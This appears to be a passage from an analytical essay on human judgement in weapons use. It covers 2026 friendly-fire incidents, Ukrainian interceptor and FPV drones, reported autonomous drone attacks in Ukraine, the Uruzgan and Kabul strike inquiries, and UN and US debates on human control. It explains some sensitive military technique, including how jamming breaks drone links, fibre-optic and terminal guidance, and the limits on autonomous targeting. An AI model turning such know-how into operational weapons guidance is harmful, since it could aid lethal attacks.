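Two friendly-fire cases this year seem to have involved fighter pilots rather than air defence crews. On 2 March three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the US campaign against Iran. US Central Command first blamed Kuwaiti air defences, without specifying which kind. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* summarises later press reports suggesting that a single Kuwaiti fighter fired three missiles. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that the fighter was responding to Iranian drones. Central Command had not confirmed this account when the two outlets published it.

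On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and rescuers pulled its pilot from the water. *“Incorrect Targeting” Brought Down the F-16 in the Strait of Hormuz* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes Central Command's preliminary finding that another US aircraft mistakenly targeted the jet after Iran had launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces.

If the early findings hold, both cases show that a person in a cockpit can make the same mistake as a crew at a console. Neither is evidence about automatic fire from ships or ground batteries, and investigators have not published the details that would show who saw what. Both shootings happened amid drone attacks, when defenders have to tell many small, slow targets apart from their own aircraft.

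### Interceptor drones over Ukraine

The Shahed-type drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities mostly fly at about 180 km/h, so a crew that detects one at 25 km has several minutes to respond. Ukrainian units increasingly shoot them down with interceptor drones, small aircraft that can exceed 300 km/h and cost far less than an air defence missile. Typically, a radar finds the target, a crew launches the interceptor towards it, and a pilot steers using video from the interceptor's camera. The pilot looks at the target, decides whether to attack and, if so, rams it or sets off a charge beside it.

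On some interceptors, software steers the final approach once the pilot has locked on to the target. The human decision then comes before terminal guidance, but it need not be final. An interceptor at 300 km/h gains about 33 metres every second on a drone fleeing at 180 km/h, so the last 500 metres take 15 seconds. A pilot who sees something wrong in that time could still turn the interceptor away, if the link holds and the design allows it.

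The pressure to automate comes mainly from the number of drones. In September 2025 Russia launched about 800 drones and decoys in one night. If 800 drones arrive over eight hours and each interception occupies a crew for ten minutes, about 17 crews have to be busy all night, even if they never miss and every drone flies past one of them. If software launched the interceptors and steered them to their targets, one person could approve targets for several interceptors. That person would still approve each target but would have less time for each, much like the robotaxi agents who answer one request after another.

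Faster drones also give crews less time to decide. Russia has begun using jet-powered versions that fly about twice as fast as the propeller-driven ones. An interceptor at 300 km/h cannot catch a drone at 360 km/h from behind, so it has to meet it head-on. The two close the last 500 metres in under three seconds, too little time for most people to notice and correct a mistake.

### Near the weapon but not the target

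Air defence crews are usually close to their weapons. A Patriot crew works in a shelter near the radar, and a ship's crew may sit a few dozen metres from the launchers, so they can hear and feel a missile leave. But they work in rooms without windows and know the target only as a symbol on a display, labelled with its speed, height and identity. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observes that people who control distant uncrewed systems perceive them only through an interface. Air defence crews also depend on an interface to identify a target, so they are remote supervisors for that task, even though they are on the scene for the launch.

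Moving the crew closer to the launcher would therefore not have prevented any of the accidents at sea or in Iraq. Looking outside would seldom help either, because a jet several kilometres away at night is at best a moving light. Crews would benefit most from independent sources of information, such as a second radar, a working IFF system or a radio call to the aircraft.

In the Red Sea, the jet crews had the clearest direct view. The crew of the first F/A-18 watched the Gettysburg's missile rise and at first assumed it was aimed at a drone. Then they saw it turn towards them. "Stop shooting at us" came over the radio, but a warning from the target can arrive only after the ship's crew has fired. A Ukrainian interceptor pilot stays on the ground but sees the target up close before attacking, through a camera on the interceptor.

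## Attack drones, remote pilots and lost links

The pilot of a small first-person-view (FPV) attack drone often sees the target far better than an air defence crew does. The pilot sits under cover several kilometres away, wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera, and flies the drone and its explosive charge into the target. This requires two radio signals, one carrying commands to the drone and one carrying video back. A pilot who loses the command signal can watch a mistake happen but not correct it, while one who loses only the video can still steer but can't see where the drone is going.

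### Why links fail close to the target

Both signals travel in nearly straight lines, so hills, buildings and trees can block them, especially when the drone flies low. Suppose the pilot's antenna is 5 metres high and 10 km from a truck, with a row of 15-metre trees between them, 200 metres from the truck. On flat ground, the drone loses its line of sight to the antenna when it drops below about 15 metres. In a shallow dive of 10 degrees at 25 metres per second, it flies the last 88 metres without a clear signal, which takes 3.5 seconds. The pilot gets no picture during that time, whereas drivers in the delay experiments got theirs a fraction of a second late. A truck moving at 30 km/h travels 29 metres in those 3.5 seconds.

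Jamming also works best near the target. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands with noise on the same frequencies, and radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the truck carries a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter, and the drone is 100 metres from the truck and 10 km from the pilot, the noise reaches the drone 10,000 times as strong as the commands. Directional antennas and rapid frequency changes reduce this disadvantage but do not remove it. The pilot's receiver is 10 km from the jammer, so the video may stay clear while the drone no longer responds.

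A pilot therefore tends to lose control just when the target is large enough on the screen to identify. The drone's design determines what happens next. Many drones cut their motors and fall. A self-driving car that loses contact can usually stop, but a drone carrying explosives over a town has no equally safe option.

### A cable for the pilot or a computer for the drone

One remedy is to replace the radio link with a very thin optical fibre, which the drone unwinds from a spool as it flies. The fibre carries both commands and video. Radio jammers cannot affect it, and the picture stays sharp when the drone is behind a hill or inside a building. Distance adds almost no delay, since light crosses 20 km of fibre in about a ten-thousandth of a second. The pilot can watch the target until impact and can still steer the drone away in the last second.

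The fibre spool takes up weight that could otherwise go to explosives or battery, and the fibre can snag on a branch or snap. The drone can't fly farther than its fibre reaches, and each drone still needs its own pilot for the whole flight.

Terminal guidance instead gives software control of the last part of the flight. The pilot marks the target, such as a truck, on the screen while the link still works. The drone's computer stores that part of the image, finds it again in each new frame, and steers to keep it in the centre. Jamming no longer matters much after that. But the software is following a pattern in an image, so if smoke hides the truck or a similar one drives in front of it, the drone may follow the wrong vehicle. Even with perfect tracking, a drone that locks on from 500 metres away at 25 metres per second flies for another 20 seconds, which is long enough for somebody to walk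 up to the truck.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the object to hit | Can a person stop the attack in the last seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Radio control | Pilot | Only while the link holds |
| Fibre-optic control | Pilot | Yes, unless the fibre breaks |
| Terminal guidance | Pilot, before the software takes over | Only if the link holds and the design allows it |
| Autonomous targeting | Software, within limits that people set | Not if the drone has no link |

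### What the hit rates measure

The best-known comparison comes from a 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. She put the success rate in Ukraine at 10 to 20% for ordinary attack drones and around 70 to 80% for drones with autonomous navigation, which don't need constant manual control or a stable link. At those rates, a crew uses an average of five to ten ordinary drones for each hit, but fewer than two drones with autonomous navigation.

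Other figures for piloted drones are somewhat higher. Watling and Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in early 2025 that 20 to 40% of Ukraine's FPV drones reached their targets. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a drone team in Ukraine, found that the team hit its intended target in 43% of sorties, or in 20 to 30% if missions called off before launch are included.

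These percentages clearly do not all measure the same thing. The comparison with guidance also relies on people in Ukraine's armed forces and drone industry, some of whom sell guidance systems. Crews may give the expensive guided drones to their best pilots, which would exaggerate the benefit, or save them for targets behind heavy jamming, which would hide some of it. Guidance probably helps a great deal under jamming, since it removes the most obvious cause of failure, but the size of the improvement is much less certain.

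A hit rate also includes hits on objects the pilot selected by mistake. Suppose pilots select the wrong object 4% of the time. If 15 of every 100 drones hit without guidance and 75 hit with it, wrong hits rise from 0.6 to 3, although they remain 4% of all hits. Now suppose a fibre-optic drone hits just as often, but its pilot notices half of the mistakes during the approach and turns away. Wrong hits then fall from 3 to 1.5. No published hit rate would show this difference, and a drone that turned away from a civilian car might count as a failure.

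### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Terminal guidance still needs a pilot to find the target over a working link, but software that also chooses the target removes that need. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, disclosed that Ukrainian forces had tested drones with such software two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. He was speaking to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

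The Ukrainian site dev.ua reports that the ten quadcopters in the test flew 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which their software searched for targets. People chose the area and the launch time, but not what the drones hit. Kokhanovskyy said that the drones had no connection, not even video, and that "everything it sees will be killed". Anyone who entered the area during those ten minutes would have become a possible target without any person knowing.

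Pilots later flew ordinary drones over the area to check the result, which Kokhanovskyy described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Such a check can find bodies and a wrecked vehicle, but it cannot establish what each of the ten drones attacked, how many missed, or whether a soldier was trying to surrender when a drone struck. It also cannot rule out that something else caused some of the damage, unless somebody had filmed the same ground just before the test.

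The disclosure comes from one man who makes and supplies this technology and has a commercial reason to stress how deadly it is, but he was also describing something his government says it does not do. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and that Ukraine prohibits using AI in the final stage of an attack. Officials at the press event said the government was discussing with companies whether to relax the rules. The test quite likely took place, but claims about the number of dead and the drones' accuracy rest almost entirely on his word.

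It also may not have been the first attack of its kind. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link, had pursued retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The panel did not establish whether the drones were choosing their own targets or whether they killed anyone.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The physical evidence is much better for an attack in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 km from the front. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. It was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone that Russia builds in large numbers. The New York Times investigated the attack, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises its findings. Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators had examined the wreckage of this drone and of other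 Molniyas that struck the city.

They found cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone had been flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones contained Jetson Orin modules, small computers made by the American company Nvidia that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the module's contents were not encrypted. Experts could therefore look at the stored terrain pictures, which the drone could use to stay on course, and at the code, which showed what kinds of objects it had learned to recognise and attack.

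From this the investigators worked out that operators had probably programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and that its software was to pick the exact point to hit as it approached, most likely the propane tanks. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), the drone failed to get round an apartment building on the way, crashed into a wall and exploded near a group of people sheltering.

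The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could call the drone back, but it doesn't show that the software chose the target. As DroneXL points out, older autopilots can fly to programmed coordinates without a link. DroneXL argues that a drone flying that way would have no use for a Jetson. That goes a little too far, since its own article describes another Russian drone, the V2U, that used the same module to navigate by matching its camera's view to stored pictures of the ground. The code is needed to tell whether a drone uses the module to look for propane tanks or only to navigate.

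The public cannot check most of the evidence about the code. Reporters saw and photographed the modules in two other, largely intact drones, but the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia identified the module from the photographs. This confirms the hardware but not what it was doing. Nvidia says that it does not sell the product in Russia and cannot track every resale. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident.

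Even if the Ukrainian account is right in every detail, the software seems to have failed to avoid a building, and probably did not mistake these people for propane tanks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim". A pilot with a working video link might have steered round the building or noticed the people beside it.

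A pilot might also have gone on to hit the petrol station, as the people who launched the drone intended. The city's acting mayor told CNN that Russian drones had hit petrol stations there 54 times in 24 days and killed four people. A person in control can prevent an attack only if they want to, and whoever sent drones to a petrol station in a city had already accepted a high risk to civilians.

### How far autonomous targeting had spread by late 2026

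Reports from the summer differ on how common these drones are. Ukrainian units said they had shot down AI-equipped Molniyas for the first time in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). Within days, Zakharchenko's *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) reported "mass" deployment. But Ukrainian officials told The New York Times in August that Russia had been testing autonomous Molniyas in the city since May. According to Meduza, both sides are still experimenting, and machine vision has been used on a large scale only to lock on to a target after an operator has chosen it.

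Both descriptions may be partly right. A region may see many such drones while the system is still being tested, and Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, thinks the Russians are using the attacks to find the system's mistakes. "AI-equipped" can also mean several things. Some V2U flights used the software only for the final approach, after a person had picked the target. A count of drones that carry a Jetson would include those flights and so overstate how many drones choose their own targets.

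Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. There have been no reports of deaths from these trials. Other countries are also developing the technology. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a Swedish drone that chose a target and bombed it using a map that a person had drawn.

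By November, the documented deaths were still few. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who argues that autonomous weapons are already killing people and need a treaty, cites only the attacks near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia. There may well have been others. A drone that sends no video leaves its own side without a recording, and its explosion usually destroys its computer. Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that nobody can verify what such a drone saw or targeted. The readable module in Zaporizhzhia is a partial exception, because investigators could learn what the software was looking for. They could do so only because some drones failed to explode and the Russians had not encrypted the contents, which Russia can easily start doing.

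Wartime sources are therefore fairly good evidence that a capability exists, but poor evidence of how often anyone uses it or how well it works. Wreckage is hard to fake in quantity, and outside companies can identify their own products in it. But the side that holds the wreckage decides what to show. Ukraine has good reasons to publicise Western chips in Russian weapons but little reason to publicise its own drones' mistakes. For both sides, reports of successful drone strikes are also easier to find than reports of flights that hit nothing.

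The incentives all favour more autonomy. Removing the link protects a drone from jamming and makes it harder to detect, because many warning systems work by detecting its radio signals. It also frees pilots for other tasks, which fibre-optic control does not. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such incentives will lead autonomous systems to replace human targeting completely. On the evidence to the end of November, this has not yet happened, since most attacks still begin with a person picking the target.

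### A clear picture of the wrong people

People with a working link also attack the wrong targets. On 21 February 2010, American helicopters fired on three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) gives the toll as up to 23 dead and 12 injured. A crew at an Air Force base in Nevada had been watching the vehicles through a Predator drone.

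The American commander on the ground thought the vehicles held insurgents who were coming round to attack his troops. He was about seven miles away and could not see them, so he relied on the Predator crew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The official inquiry, led by Major General Timothy McHale, found that the crew had given the commander inaccurate reports and had ignored or played down information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. McHale, quoted by CTV News, also blamed "poorly functioning" command posts for failing to give the commander the evidence that the vehicles were not hostile.

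The drone crew had enough time to correct their first impression. The inquiry credits the commander with "tactical patience" for letting the situation develop for several hours, but the crew seem to have used those hours to confirm what they already thought. The helicopter crews were far closer to the vehicles than anyone in Nevada, but they also relied on the drone crew's interpretation when they attacked.

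Stars and Stripes reports that after the attack, the special operations headquarters at first refused to report that civilians had probably died, although the Predator's video showed women and children at the scene. Four officers received reprimands and two junior officers received milder admonishments. In its response, the US Air Force (2010) blamed problems with communication, experience and decisions in both air and ground units.

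Eleven years later, an American drone crew and its commanders made a similar mistake in Kabul. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation, a missile killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. A strike cell in Qatar had misidentified Ahmadi as a threat and followed his car around the city. Janes reports that General Chris Donahue, the commander at Kabul airport, approved the launch. He too depended on what others saw on a screen, even though he was in the same city as the target.

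Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, attributed the strike to communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new information as support for what one already believes. The Intercept (2021) reports that these errors built up over eight hours of aerial surveillance. Said's team also found a child in the video from two minutes before the launch. Said told reporters that nobody had noticed the child at the time, according to CBS News.

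Two minutes is 240 times the half-second delay on the remotely driven car in Luxembourg, so a faster link would have made no difference. A person whose only job was to look for civilians might have helped, but this is uncertain because the investigators who replayed the video already knew that children had died, while the people in the strike cell were looking for a bomber. The replay shows everything that was visible on the screen, and even an alert person would have seen less at the time.

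The two inquiries are stronger evidence than anything yet published about the attacks near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia, because the investigators had the video and the communications. But in both, the American military was investigating itself. The Pentagon classified Said's full report and released only a fact sheet, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). Said found no violation of the law and described the failure as an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people.

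He also warned against drawing conclusions about other strikes from one carried out under such pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes this, arguing that the case raises questions about the methods behind the whole programme. Uruzgan supports that view, at least on recognition. There too, a crew had hours to watch, decided early that it was seeing a threat and discounted evidence that did not fit. Two failures cannot show how often this happens, but they make it hard to treat Kabul as an isolated case.

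### A misidentification on the ground

Soldiers on the scene can make the same kind of mistake. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khost, in eastern Afghanistan. Ramos (2026) recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People* that intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, wounding two Rangers, one of them by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

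"Every input I had pointed in the same direction," Ramos writes. The agreement was probably weaker evidence than it seemed. If three sources are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in only 1 in 1,000 cases. But the snipers and the gunners may have been looking at the same movement, and anyone who had heard about the intercepts would have been expecting the enemy. If one source's mistake leads the others to make it too, all three will be wrong in up to 10% of cases. People watching the same video feed can also share a mistake in this way.

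Ramos was on the scene, but like the commander in Uruzgan he relied on what others told him. The men who saw the movement were tired, under fire and looking through scopes. His account is also one man's memory of an event 17 years earlier, told to support an argument, and it includes no comparison with how a drone crew would have interpreted the same movement. It is still a useful counterexample to the idea that having soldiers on the ground would have been enough to save the families in Uruzgan and Kabul.

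Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. But he would use it to inform the person who decides. He considers it a mistake to let a machine make the decision in close combat on the ground, even though he got that decision wrong himself.

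## Arguments and rules on human judgement in weapons

Ramos wants a person to decide on every attack in close combat, even though he got such a decision wrong. Other supporters of human control disagree about whether the human decision must come at each attack, while the weapon is on its way, or before launch. Some critics doubt that a person watching a fast machine decides anything. Governments have argued about this at the United Nations for more than ten years, and most of the phrases they have produced are vague enough to fit several of these views.

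### Approving each attack

The philosopher Peter Asaro made the strictest case for individual approval in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He argued that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged that force legitimate "in each and every case". His argument does not depend on machines making more mistakes than people. The law of war, or international humanitarian law, requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants, take precautions, and weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Asaro thought these requirements call for judgements about the particular situation, and that only someone who can make those judgements can also refuse to attack.

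The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC says it is hard to imagine using autonomous weapons against people in realistic combat without risking unlawful attacks on civilians, or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Under the ban on targeting people, a human would have to choose every human target, but software could still choose which tanks to attack.

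Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon kills. That is enough time to press a button but, judging by the field trials Mutzenich described, not to understand an unfamiliar scene. The group would exempt time-critical defensive systems, because five seconds is far too long for a ship's crew facing a missile they detected late. It would also let commanders waive the rule in other cases, and those with the most targets would be the most tempted to waive it.

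The strongest evidence against individual approval comes from attacks that people approved. An American general approved the Kabul strike after hours of surveillance, and it killed ten civilians. Asaro could answer that the general was at least able to refuse, and that others can ask him why he didn't. That is a moral reason to keep approval, but it isn't evidence that approval saves lives.

### Keeping the power to abort

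A scene can change after someone has approved an attack. For example, a child may walk up to a truck after a drone has locked on to it. People who want continuing supervision therefore want someone to be able to stop the weapon at any point before it hits.

At the UN talks in September 2026, delegates discussed wording, apparently from Ireland, that would require people to "retain the capacity to give effect to" their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. According to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore's delegate objected that constant human control contradicts the idea of autonomy. The delegate gave the example of air defence against threats that arrive within seconds, when a human probably could not intervene meaningfully.

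Singapore took the proposal to require more than its wording does, since people can have the ability to stop a weapon without constantly controlling it. But its example is a good one, because an operator given an abort button cannot fulfil the duty to use it if an interception lasts three seconds.

For slower weapons, the difficulty is usually maintaining the communication link with the operator. The designer has to choose what a drone does when it loses contact. If it breaks off the attack, an enemy with a jammer can defeat every drone of that type. If it carries on, the operator can't abort the attack whenever the enemy jams the link. Connecting the drone by optical fibre avoids this choice but limits its range. Supervision until impact is therefore feasible for some weapons but has serious drawbacks for others, and a general rule requiring it would in practice ban many of the weapons that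 armies most want.

### Setting the limits beforehand

Several governments think that people can exercise enough control before the launch. Israel's delegate told the September meeting that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, and the planning and activation of a mission, without continuous supervision. Canada's delegate said that control can be direct or indirect, and that people can exercise it before or during an attack. The ICRC wants much stricter rules than Israel does, but agrees on this point. Its delegate said that the law requires people to control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

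The usual limits are on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Limits on area and duration reduce the number of objects the weapon can meet that it could wrongly attack. Suppose one civilian lorry enters each square kilometre of a district every hour, and the software mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for military ones. A weapon that searches one square kilometre for ten minutes will meet 0.17 lorries on average and wrongly attack about one in every 600 flights. With the same software, a weapon that searches ten square kilometres for two hours will meet 20 on average and wrongly attack about one in every five flights.

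But limiting the area and time is not enough. The drones that Kokhanovskyy described near Bakhmut were supposed to kill everything they saw within an area and a period of minutes that people had chosen. The type of target matters at least as much. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops, which is a lawful target only while the army is using it. A machine that attacks the bus an hour later, when it is back in civilian use, will hit civilians even if it has recognised the bus correctly. The ICRC's restriction would also have ruled out attacking the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, whether or not a person was watching.

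At the September meeting, Bangladesh raised the main objection to advance control. Its delegate warned that language about "indirect" control should not let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural", and wanted judgement to stay meaningful in the circumstances in which force is used. Someone who marks an area on a map in the morning cannot know that an ambulance will drive into it in the afternoon. A shorter time limit reduces this risk, but only a person or machine that can recognise the ambulance can remove it. Advance limits work best at sea or in the upper air, where few civilians pass and their routes are known, and worst in cities.

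### Supervision as a formality

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology and the organisation behind it. The Army board's proposal to reprimand the Patriot tactical director in 2003 looks like an example, since he ordered the release of a weapon that other people had configured.

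Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a related argument that automation bias, short decision windows and the difference in speed between people and machines will turn on-the-loop supervision into a rubber stamp.

Critics most often cite Israel's use of a targeting system called Lavender in Gaza. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes Lavender as having generated tens of thousands of potential human targets from October 2023, with a reported error rate of 10%. Operators often spent only about 20 seconds on each target. These figures come from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers interviewed by +972 Magazine in 2024, who said the check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed the account and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

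If the officers were right, the shortage of time was largely the army's choice, since it was not responding to an incoming missile. One person would need about 56 hours to check 10,000 targets at 20 seconds each. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 1,670 hours, which 20 people working eight hours a day could finish in less than 11 days. The officers' 20 seconds was also four times the minimum under a five-second rule, so a minimum time does little if the person has nothing useful to check.

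The critics have a weaker case if they conclude that the supervisor should be removed, because that would take away a scapegoat without making anyone else answer for the attack. The American reply is that the commanders, operators and officials who design, approve and use a weapon are already responsible. That is formally true, and the Lieber Institute's authors accept the principle, but they doubt that it would hold in a large and long war. An army could meet Elish's objection more directly by recording which decisions the operator had the time and information to make, and holding senior officers responsible for the rest.

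### Disagreements about the facts

Much of this argument is hard to settle because the two sides disagree about what people and machines can do. One dispute is whether people catch errors in the time they have. The evidence so far is mixed. Attentive people quickly notice obvious faults, but a little more time would probably not have helped the Patriot and Gettysburg crews, whose displays did not show the error.

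Whether delay loses battles depends mostly on the weapon's job, and in interception it plainly does. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a legal minimum for human involvement, but it grants that the side that observes, decides and acts faster has an advantage in other kinds of fighting too, and that a drone without autonomy may be useless once it loses its link. But an advantage over a whole campaign does not make every attack urgent. A parked truck may leave in a minute, but a bridge will still be there tomorrow, so an army that demands the same speed for both gives up a useful check on the bridge attack for no military gain.

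The disagreement about misidentification is the hardest to resolve. In September, Russia told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties that autonomous weapons have major advantages and can significantly reduce harm. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that a machine could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do, partly because it would not shoot out of fear or revenge. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that software trained on pictures of one place can make errors with high confidence in another; for example, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do badly in Russia or Germany.

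Both could be right about different targets. Few things other than a missile fly fast and low over the open sea, whereas an armed man in a street may be a soldier, a policeman or a shopkeeper. A fair comparison would give trained crews and software the same sensor data on the same targets, including civilian ones, in conditions for which neither had prepared. None of the combat records above comes close to this. Even with equal error rates, crews and software would not be equally safe, because different people tend to make different mistakes, while every copy of a program can make the same mistake at the same time.

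### When both sides have fast weapons

The escalation argument is about how the enemy's machines respond to one army's mistakes. Suppose a false track leads one side's system to fire. The other side's system detects a real missile and attacks the launcher, which gives the first system a real attack to answer. If each system needs ten seconds to detect a shot and reply, they will have exchanged 30 shots in five minutes. By then the original error hardly matters, because both sides have casualties. A human delay at any step would give someone a chance to ask whether the first track was real.

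*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia. Players representing countries that included the United States, China, Japan and North Korea put their forces on more autonomous settings, partly to signal resolve. Some systems on those settings then used force in situations that the players had not foreseen and in which they did not want to fight. The researchers concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game.

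This is useful evidence that the mechanism is plausible, and that leaders may switch on autonomy for political reasons unrelated to reaction time. It cannot show how likely such escalation is, because it was only one game and people had to decide how imaginary weapons would behave, so the escalation depended partly on their assumptions. The researchers also did not replay the same crisis with slower weapons, and it might have escalated with those too, given that the Vincennes shot down an airliner on a human order.

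The argument also applies much less to some automatic weapons than to others. A system that shoots only at incoming missiles does not attack anything with people in it, as long as it identifies its targets correctly. Armies could therefore let machines intercept missiles without human approval and still require a person to approve any attack on the launcher. That would break the chain at its second step, but it would also give a mobile launcher a few minutes to escape, which a government might not accept in a war.

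### What the American directive requires

The main American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department issued it in 2012 and updated it in 2023, and the Lieber Institute still treated the 2023 version as current in May 2026.

The requirement depends almost entirely on the word "appropriate", which the directive does not define. American officials say this is deliberate because the right level of human judgement varies with the weapon, the mission and even the function within one weapon. A Lieber Institute article suggests that a defensive system against drones in a high-threat area may need less human input at the time of use than a loitering munition (a drone that circles in search of a target) over a city. This flexibility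 is sensible, but it lets the department that wants the weapon decide how much human judgement is enough.

The same paper states that, in practice, commanders and operators must be able to understand, intervene in and override the system when necessary. This overstates the directive's requirements. The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Only the subtype it calls "operator-supervised" must let a person step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

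The requirement for human judgement also applies to weapons covered by the well-known exception for defence. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this review if they defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and if they target objects, not people. The 2023 version extended the exemption to the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles. The exemption suits weapons such as Phalanx and Patriot. For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

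Another clause of the directive comes closest to advance control. It requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and to stop or ask the operator if it cannot. The department sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intends a week-long search of a whole province could apparently satisfy this clause.

### What the UN experts agreed

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and whose members decide by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts spent three years on a draft text. In 2025 its chair was still asking which factors should determine the amount and timing of human judgement, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The group's working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, called for "context-appropriate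 human judgement and control".

That phrase was dropped. In March 2026 more than 70 countries supported a binding standard of this kind, but the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", as the Lieber Institute reports. In September the chair proposed "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the group to put "human" before both nouns.

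The dispute was mainly about the change in word order. A reader naturally takes the old phrase to mean that both the judgement and the control are human, whereas the new one requires only the judgement to be human. Software that keeps a drone inside a boundary can therefore count as control. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase suggested continuous human control of the weapon. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs. Greece accepted the new wording on the understanding that humans would exercise the control, though Israel may not have thought it was agreeing to that.

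The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Its chair told the preparatory meeting that the report required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, along with measures for exercising them. The drafts listed limits on targets, area and duration among these measures. But the ICRC's delegate pointed out that week that the text set no maximum area or time, and that some measures required only that a user be able to impose a limit, not that the user impose one. Delegates also disagreed on whether the list was a minimum. The ICRC said every measure was required, while Canada said the measures were not cumulative obligations.

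Turkey joined the consensus after its delegate told the United Nations meeting that, as Turkey read it, the text creates no new legal standards and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia said the following week that states should decide for themselves what forms human control takes. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted to use the text as the basis for a treaty.

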